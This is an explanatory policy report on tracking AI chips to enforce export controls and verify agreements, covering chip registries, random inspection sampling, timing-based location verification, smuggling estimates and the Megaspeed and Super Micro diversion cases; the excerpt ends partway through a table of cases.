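# Tracking AI chips: registries, inspections and anti-smuggling measures as a way to verify agreements

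## AI chips, where they are made and how their export is controlled

AI chip tracking means recording how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them, from the factory to the data centre, and checking that the records are true. An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor built to train and run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips running together for weeks. People who want enforceable rules for AI often start with the chips because they have to be manufactured, shipped and supplied with power, which makes them easier to track than software that anyone can copy.

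Nobody has an exact count of AI chips. The best public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that uses earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing performance of different chips as the number of H100s needed to match it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at around 20 million by May. The underlying data set, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, covers the chip designers Nvidia (from 2022), Google (from 2023), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei (from 2024). Because it counts sales, it cannot show where any particular chip ended up.

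The largest owners of AI chips are easier to identify than the many smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The other 29 per cent was spread over a great many owners and came to more than four million H100-equivalents, if the world total was about 15 million. Estimates by country are rougher. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest of figures from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent.

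### From the factory to the data centre

Making an Nvidia H200, a more capable relative of the H100, starts with an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells these machines, though Reuters has reported that China has built a prototype. A step that only one or a few firms can perform is called a chokepoint.

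The ASML machine stands in a factory in Taiwan that belongs to TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, which manufactures the H200 for Nvidia. TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). In *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the market researcher IDC, Zeng (2026) defines the industry more broadly and expects TSMC's share to reach 44 per cent in 2026. Neither figure is specific to AI chips, where TSMC's share is almost certainly higher because Nvidia and AMD both depend on its most advanced lines. TSMC's lead is not permanent, though. Intel and Samsung both had products with the newest generation of circuitry, called 2-nanometre, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean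 Report May 2026* (2026).

An AI chip needs both a processor and high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package using a process it calls CoWoS, for which Zeng reports a capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month. Packaging is somewhat less concentrated than fabrication. When TSMC's lines are full, excess orders for AI chips go to the Taiwanese packaging firms ASE and SPIL, according to the trade site SemiMedia. Anyone counting chips therefore has to keep track of them as they move between companies' plants.

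Nvidia designs and sells the H200 but owns none of these factories. Estimates of its market share also depend on how the market is defined. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a range of 80 to 95 per cent. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, gives Nvidia more than 60 per cent of total AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making up most of the remainder. The two figures are probably compatible, because Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres and a survey of chips on sale would miss many of them.

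Up to this point in the supply chain, a tracker has perhaps a dozen companies to deal with, but many more are involved afterwards. Nvidia typically sells its chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers, usually with eight chips each. The server builder may sell directly to a cloud provider or an AI laboratory, or the server may pass through several layers of distributors and resellers. On a large order, Grunewald and Fist explain, the buyer, the server builder and Nvidia often negotiate together, so Nvidia at least knows who claims to be buying. On a small order that has changed hands three times, Nvidia may know nothing about the buyer. Setting up a shell company to act as the buyer costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while investigators can take years to find out what the company really does.

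Sellers also have little reason to check more closely where their chips go. US law imposes criminal penalties only on exporters who break the rules wilfully, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards a company for knowing as little as possible about where its chips end up, as long as it does the minimum checks. Nvidia responds that illicit trade would burden its business and that it insists on its partners' compliance.

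### Licences and the rules since 2022

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. It writes the rules on which goods need a licence and investigates people who ship without one. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. These applications covered many kinds of goods, including machine tools and software as well as chips.

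US export controls can apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, including the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a Malaysian company that resells a controlled server to China needs a licence, just as an exporter in California would. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that the rules forbid, and smuggling is diversion across a border.

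The controls on AI chips date from October 2022, when BIS began to require a licence for sending the most powerful ones to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions modified to stay under the limits. In October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those chips too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that BIS also began to apply the licence requirement according to where a buyer was headquartered, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid it by taking delivery in another country.

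In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export the H200 or equivalent chips to China. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half its shipments to US customers, and that the recipient screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment, so H200s bound for China go from Taiwan to the United States first.

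The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might be diverted. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale. The rule also covers chips that are not diverted. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that rents out computing power above a set threshold, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This complicates tracking schemes, because even a perfect record of where a chip is and who owns it doesn't show who is using it over the network. Epoch AI has had to estimate that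 separately, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Licence files are not a substitute for tracking. In November 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives released records of BIS approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, all marked "Approved, not shipped", as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping. But Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for its approval, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licence files alone would not have shown that the chips were there. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China,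 so under those rules the chips had already reached China, even though Beijing had not yet let them in.

### How BIS checks

BIS carries out end-use checks to find out whether goods are at the location given in their paperwork. A pre-licence check, done before shipment, establishes that the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, visits the buyer to see that the goods are there and being used as declared. BIS staff then rate the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused access or could not be found.

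BIS made about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, according to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 in 73 countries, including 54 pre-licence checks and 1,786 post-shipment verifications. The total covers every kind of controlled good, and the published figures do not show how many checks concerned AI chips.

Post-shipment checks are sparsest in China and Hong Kong, where export controls matter most. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports there for verification in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,000. This ratio understates coverage of sensitive goods, because the total includes ordinary goods that don't need inspection. More seriously, of the 642 verifications that BIS opened for China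 and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its files, and 23 of those checks had never been made. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. Their case-tracking software could not alert them to overdue work, so a supervisor had to open each file to find it.

Staffing is part of the reason export controls are hard to enforce abroad. According to a bill before Congress, in the text on Congress.wiki, the United States had 11 export control officers abroad as of 2025. Grunewald and Fist count six for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They add that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly restrict what BIS can investigate inside China.

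### Where the idea of tracking chips came from

The proposal to track individual AI chips grew out of a plan to inspect a random sample of them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, asked how a government could confirm that nobody had broken an agreed rule on large training runs. He proposed that each chip should occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a random sample of chips against those records.

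But inspectors can only draw a random sample from the chips they know about. A developer with 10,000 chips missing from the inspectors' records could hand over all its others without revealing them. These missing chips are called undeclared chips. To prevent them, Shavit's plan needed a directory that tied each chip's identity number to an owner, starting at the factory. In March 2023, Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation and that governments might never locate some of them. The number of chips has grown greatly since then.

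Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed the same kind of record for a more immediate purpose, countering chip smuggling. Fist directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress and is an adjunct fellow at CNAS, and Grunewald works on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In their October 2023 paper for CNAS, they wrote that BIS had "no reliable way of knowing where chips are supposed to be located". They recommended a chip registry, a central record of individual chips, their owners and their locations, with random inspections to check its accuracy. By June 2025, after journalists had reported large-scale smuggling, Fist and Grunewald were proposing a scaled-down version that BIS could set up under its existing powers and budget.

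### Enforcement and verification

The Shavit and CNAS papers call for similar records for different purposes, and a scheme that serves one purpose well may be useless for the other.

BIS does enforcement, in which a state uses the records to catch people who break its own export rules. The state can keep the records secret and prosecute whoever it catches, and the records only have to satisfy its own officials and courts. It can also tolerate some smuggling. Fist and Grunewald thought in 2023 that holding smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder Chinese developers.

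The parties to an agreement would verify each other's compliance. Neither can prosecute the other, and the suspected cheat may be a government, with its own customs service and spies to help it. Shavit assumes an opponent that is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. With such an opponent, the records have to convince a rival that has no reason to trust whoever keeps them.

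They also have to cover different chips. The CNAS proposal of June 2025 would have companies notify BIS when controlled chips change location or owner, but only if a foreign place or party is involved. If an American server builder sold chips to an American cloud company for a data centre in Texas, neither would have to report the sale. In practice, companies would also never report chips that Huawei designs and Chinese companies make and install. These gaps don't matter for stopping smuggling into China, but they would leave out most of the chips covered by an agreement between the United States and China.

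## Recording each chip and checking where it is

A chip registry needs enough information about each chip for an official to find it and to know whom to ask if it is missing. Under the draft rule in the 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist, BIS would receive each item's serial number, product name and export classification, and a note of whether the owner has declared the item lost. It would also receive the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of the company that owns or runs the site, with the dates when the transfer starts and ends. The owner and the site need separate fields because a cloud provider often keeps its servers in a building that another company runs.

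### Who reports, and when

The 2023 CNAS paper proposed collecting this information as a condition of an export licence. BIS would approve licences by default, and in return exporters would have to report where the chips went, much as exporters of certain high-performance computers already do. Later owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. This would produce a fairly complete record of exported chips, but BIS would have more licence applications to process.

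The 2025 version drops the licence. Whoever owned the chips before a transfer would email BIS a spreadsheet by the end of the following month. This would apply when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or address within any three months and the transfer involved a foreign company or place. Grunewald and Fist adapted the text from an existing rule on thermal imaging cameras and thought BIS could adopt it within its current budget. Moving chips between two of a company's own buildings would count as a change of location. A lease would not count as a change of ownership, so an owner could lease a whole server hall to a new customer without telling BIS if the servers stayed in place.

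The threshold of 100 spares small buyers the paperwork, but smugglers can also stay below it. Grunewald and Fist assume in their own model of the trade that each seller of smuggled chips handles between 17 and 1,000 a month. A seller at the low end would move 51 chips a quarter and never have to report. The draft also doesn't specify whether a server containing eight chips counts as one item or eight. If it counts as one, a company could move 800 chips a quarter without reporting to BIS. A lower threshold would add little work for large sellers, which probably track this information already and could automate the reports. It would mainly burden small distributors, who would have to fill in the forms by hand.

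Resales between two foreign companies are harder to register than the original sale. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a possible US registry, found that Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could register new chips by working with two or three companies. But the group found no US precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The US would have to extend the foreign direct product rule, and the group expected allies to object. Grunewald and Fist rely on the threat of fines and of being added to the Entity List, the BIS blacklist, which would cut a company off from further supplies. That threat should persuade a distributor who wants more chips next year to report its sales, but a shell company set up for a single order has little to lose. Its supplier would already have reported selling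 it the chips, though, so investigators would at least know the last recorded buyer.

All of this depends on matching each record to a physical chip. Anyone can copy a serial number onto another label, so the draft rule asks for the most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can read on the device. Recent AI chips store a secret cryptographic key, which is a better identifier. In a process called attestation, an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Attestation fails if someone extracts the key, because any computer could then produce the chip's signatures. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware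 instead, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests, though telling millions of chips apart would be much harder.

### Inspecting a random sample

If nobody checks a chip registry, its accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who report to it. Checking every chip would be impractical, and CNAS argued in 2023 that it is also unnecessary. A large AI cluster needs thousands of chips, so inspectors only have to detect smuggling on that scale, which they can do by checking a small random sample.

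Suppose the registry lists S chips and N of them are missing from their recorded places. A chip drawn at random is in its place with probability 1 − N/S, and the chance that n draws in a row all find their chips is (1 − N/S) multiplied by itself n times. Inspectors who want confidence p of finding at least one missing chip need that chance to fall to 1 − p. Solving for n gives the CNAS formula:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

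CNAS estimated that about 1 million controlled chips were outside the United States in 2023. To be 90 per cent confident of noticing if 10,000 were missing, inspectors would need 229 checks. Repeating the exercise every half-year takes about 460 checks a year, a quarter of the number of end-use checks that BIS already makes. The number rises quickly, though, as the missing chips become a smaller share of the total:

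| Chips on record (S) | Missing chips to notice (N) | Checks per half-year at 90 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1 million | 100 | about 23,000 |

The bottom row matters because Fist and Grunewald's target for smuggling was that low. Their inspection programme could give good evidence that smugglers were not taking tens of thousands of chips, but it could not show that the number had fallen to hundreds.

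To keep costs down, CNAS suggested that owners post their chips to the inspectors. Every two weeks BIS would draw a set of identity numbers and tell the owners to send those chips to the nearest of 30 US Commercial Service offices. The deadline would, in theory, be too short for anyone to fetch a chip back from China first. Staff would match the identity number, look for tampering, check the postal receipts and return the chip within a day or two. If a chip failed to arrive, BIS could investigate its present and past owners, visit the site or temporarily bar the owner from receiving more exports. Data centres would face little disruption, because the programme would remove only about one chip in 2,000 each year. CNAS estimated that operators already replace around 100 in 2,000 because of ordinary breakdowns.

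The estimated cost was about $11 million a year, nearly all of it fixed. Three central staff and one in each office would cost $9.9 million, and a stock of replacement chips would cost another $800,000. Each inspection would add about $200, so ten times as many inspections would raise the total from $10.9 million to $11.8 million. A pilot that used existing BIS inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

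The weak point of this plan is mail-in inspection. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged several ways of locating chips by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that mail-in inspection fell short on security. Video inspections and inventory software did too. An owner might easily cheat a mail-in inspection, since southern China is a short flight from Hanoi or Bangkok and one chip fits in hand luggage. Visiting the site is more secure, but it costs more per chip, and the CNAS budget does not allow for hundreds of visits.

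A visit can mislead too, because it only shows where a chip was on that day. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Random draws that continue for years are harder to beat than one visit after delivery. But the formula assumes that every check of a missing chip exposes the loss, and no inspection is that reliable. If a check exposes only half of the losses, N/S becomes N/2S, and the number of checks needed per half-year rises from 229 to about 460. Doubling the sample would be cheap, but nobody knows the true detection rate, and a smuggler who has found a dependable way to fool inspectors could push it close to zero.

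Smugglers could also claim that missing chips had broken. If 5 per cent of 1 million chips fail each year, owners will report 50,000 failures, five times the number of missing chips that the inspectors are looking for. A smuggler could hide stolen chips among them unless BIS asked to see the remains or the manufacturer's receipt for a returned part. Honest mistakes in the records would also cause false alarms. If one record in 200 contains such a mistake, a sample of 229 will turn up at least one apparent loss about two times in three. A single missing chip would therefore be weak evidence of smuggling until somebody had investigated it, and the programme's budget would have to cover those investigations.

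BIS could reduce the work by concentrating on risky buyers. If trusted cloud companies held half of the 1 million chips and inspectors skipped them, BIS would need 114 checks instead of 229, provided that the trusted companies' chips really were accounted for. CNAS also considered exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer. That exemption looks more dangerous, because a smuggler could get 10,000 chips through 1,250 orders of eight.

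As with Shavit's plan, no sample can include undeclared chips. At the start, the largest group of undeclared chips would be those sold before the registry opened.

### Timing a chip's answer

Location verification would let BIS or a chip designer check far more chips than inspectors could visit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, compared possible methods and found those that measure delay the most promising. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

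Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer reaches the server 5 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. In case the owner has a faster link than ordinary fibre, an inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 750 km.

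An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. A computer next to the server can't answer for the chip, because it doesn't have the key and can't know the random number in advance. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, while a slow one could mean a congested network, a distant chip or an evasive owner. Grunewald made the same point in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, saying that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". The rule therefore has to require the owner to produce a fast enough answer or explain why there isn't one.

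How useful this is depends on where the servers are. Johor, in southern Malaysia, is more than 2,000 km from mainland China, so a chip that answers a server in Johor within 5 milliseconds is easily shown to be outside mainland China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about a millisecond. That includes the time taken to compute the signature, unless the inspectors can subtract a known signing time. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

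CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the number from another news report. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports mandatory verification, gives a median of about 60 miles. The two figures are compatible, since the first describes the best case and the second a typical one. Both are precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city, so the method can't confirm the street address in a registry.

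CSET still rated physical inspection highly. Of the methods it reviewed, only inspection and timed answers met its four criteria, Feldgoise told Tavenner. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling patterns, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed answers did. They recommend visits as a supplement, particularly for following up a chip that has stopped answering. That seems right, because a timed answer can flag a chip but only a person at the site can find out what happened to it.

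### Nvidia's tool and the argument over feasibility

Nvidia already has a version of this called Fleet Intelligence, free software introduced in 2025 that a data centre operator installs to monitor its chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, lists its functions as mapping a company's chips around the world, watching for faults and using cryptography to check that the chips are intact. The software estimates location by measuring the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs, according to the news report *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. In that report, an Nvidia official compared the accuracy to that of other internet-based services.

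On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool. This would let them prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data centre chips and that the company would also keep inspecting customers' sites. Even if each of those chips performed as well as two or three H100s, they would make up only a few per cent of Nvidia's share of the world total.

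The announcement leaves out much of what a regulator would need to know. As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chip models and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. It also did not say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit. The obvious penalty would be losing access to new chips, which might work on companies that plan to keep buying. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped get orders approved.

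A bigger limitation is that the requirement applies only to cloud companies. When Grunewald and Fist modelled smuggling in 2024, they gave a 75 per cent chance that the only major route was shell companies making small purchases from resellers, and a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were also using cloud companies as fronts. A tool that cloud companies install on their own servers would do nothing about chips that a reseller ships straight to China.

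The chip industry has argued against making such tracking compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

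Foster has an interest in the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but the public evidence points the same way. Network researchers have located computers by timing their responses since at least 2004. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of security experts has located an H100 this way, and Nvidia now offers a commercial service. Older chips may be an obstacle. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the H100 and H200. The H100 demonstration suggests that this limit is at least partly Nvidia's choice.

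Fleet Intelligence's location check is more fairly called untested than infeasible, because nobody has published a test of it against an owner with money, physical access and a reason to cheat. The chips it covers today belong to customers who chose to install it, and a smuggler would behave differently. A smuggler who extracted the key from a chip in China could copy it to a computer in Malaysia, which could then answer every request with the delay expected of a chip in Malaysia.

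## How chips have escaped the records and what has been done about it

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. Researchers estimate the number from court cases, news reports and online advertisements, and their estimates have risen steeply. In 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers were moving hundreds to low thousands of chips that year, and gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist put the 2024 figure between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Their median estimate was 140,000, about eleven times CNAS's figure of 12,500.

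### How researchers estimate smuggling

Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers, and in the other, cloud companies buy in bulk and send part of their stock to China. For each route, the model multiplies a few uncertain quantities, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each one handles. It repeats the calculation many times with different values, then weights the routes by how likely they are.

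The inputs are weak. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses some of them, the model assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips, close to the published median. But the highest figure for chips per seller is almost 60 times the lowest, and the range rests largely on what dealers told journalists. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest deals would never be advertised, so this estimate could be too high or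 too low.

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. On the export side, Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced that total to allow for false allegations, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. This method gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by average sales per seller, as Grunewald and Fist had done, and got a median of 700,000.

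The agreement between these two results is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unfinished cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the alleged total on the export side. The calculation on the Chinese side uses ranges from Grunewald and Fist, so it isn't an independent check on their work.

Nor does the difference between 140,000 and 660,000 mean that smuggling grew almost fivefold. The smaller figure counts chips smuggled in 2024, and the larger one counts computing power smuggled up to the end of 2025. By then smugglers had moved on to newer chips such as Nvidia's B200, which Epoch AI's figures treat as about two and a half H100s. In the same units the estimates are close. Epoch AI's comparison includes one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS figure to 2025:

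| Period | Earlier estimates, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | 378,000 (ChinaTalk) | 466,000 | 663,000 |

These are medians, so the rows don't add up exactly. The ranges around them are very wide. Grunewald and Fist's 2024 range, for example, runs from 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

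Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on dealers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or less than 0.5% of the gap in the trade figures.

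Large-scale smuggling is therefore very likely, but its size is unknown to within a factor of five or more.

### Megaspeed and the chips that Nvidia could not find

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia could not find the remaining 50,000 or so, about 37 per cent of the total.

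A very small random inspection would have revealed a gap of that size, but BIS has no list of all 136,000 chips from which to draw a sample. By the sampling formula, five chips drawn from such a list would have had a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. A sample of 100 would have given the missing share to within about ten percentage points.

Chips that an auditor can't find are not necessarily smuggled. Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But it has not said how many were in those warehouses, and Grunewald notes that two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that staff had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia,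 where some equipment was still in boxes. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang said Nvidia stopped shipments when Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let its staff inspect some of the boxes. Megaspeed denies smuggling. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

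A registry would have made this dispute easier to settle. The CNAS draft rule would have required Megaspeed to report each large movement of chips to a new address. Keeping chips in an unreported warehouse would then have been a violation even if they had never gone to China, and BIS could have acted on it without proving smuggling.

The Megaspeed investigation has taken years. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases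 details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police have found no offence, but investigations continue.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chips might have come from earlier orders or from another seller, and a record of each transfer would show which.

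### Super Micro and the replica servers

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe a way to fool inspectors who go to the right building and count the machines there. The Department of Justice announced charges in March 2026 against a co-founder of a US server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The announcement does not name the manufacturer, but news reports identify it as Super Micro.

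According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. When the manufacturer audited the buyer's stock that August, the defendants allegedly had thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers. They allegedly also prepared some of these replicas for a later Commerce Department inspection, with serial-number labels attached.

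An inspector who counted these machines, or compared their labels with a list, could have found nothing wrong. Attestation is harder to fake, because a replica has no working chip to sign the inspector's random number. Inspectors would have to choose servers themselves, have them unpacked and switch them on, which is slow in a warehouse. But a random sample of a few dozen would be enough to expose a fraud in which most of the stock was fake.

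The buyer's paperwork also gave reason for suspicion, even without a site visit. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, but the reported buyer was in Thailand, which has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A registry could flag orders like this automatically if it recorded the power supply at each site.

A registry would be less effective against dishonest sellers. The co-founder sat on the manufacturer's board, and prosecutors say the defendants and the buyer's executives used false documents to get the orders past the manufacturer's compliance staff. If the manufacturer had reported these sales, the registry would have recorded the same false information.

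The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea supports part of this account, but it does not prove that Liaw is guilty or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

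Across the larger cases, the quantities that defendants have admitted are much smaller than the quantities that investigators suspect:

| Case | Amount at issue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea agreement; the chips are believed to have reached China |
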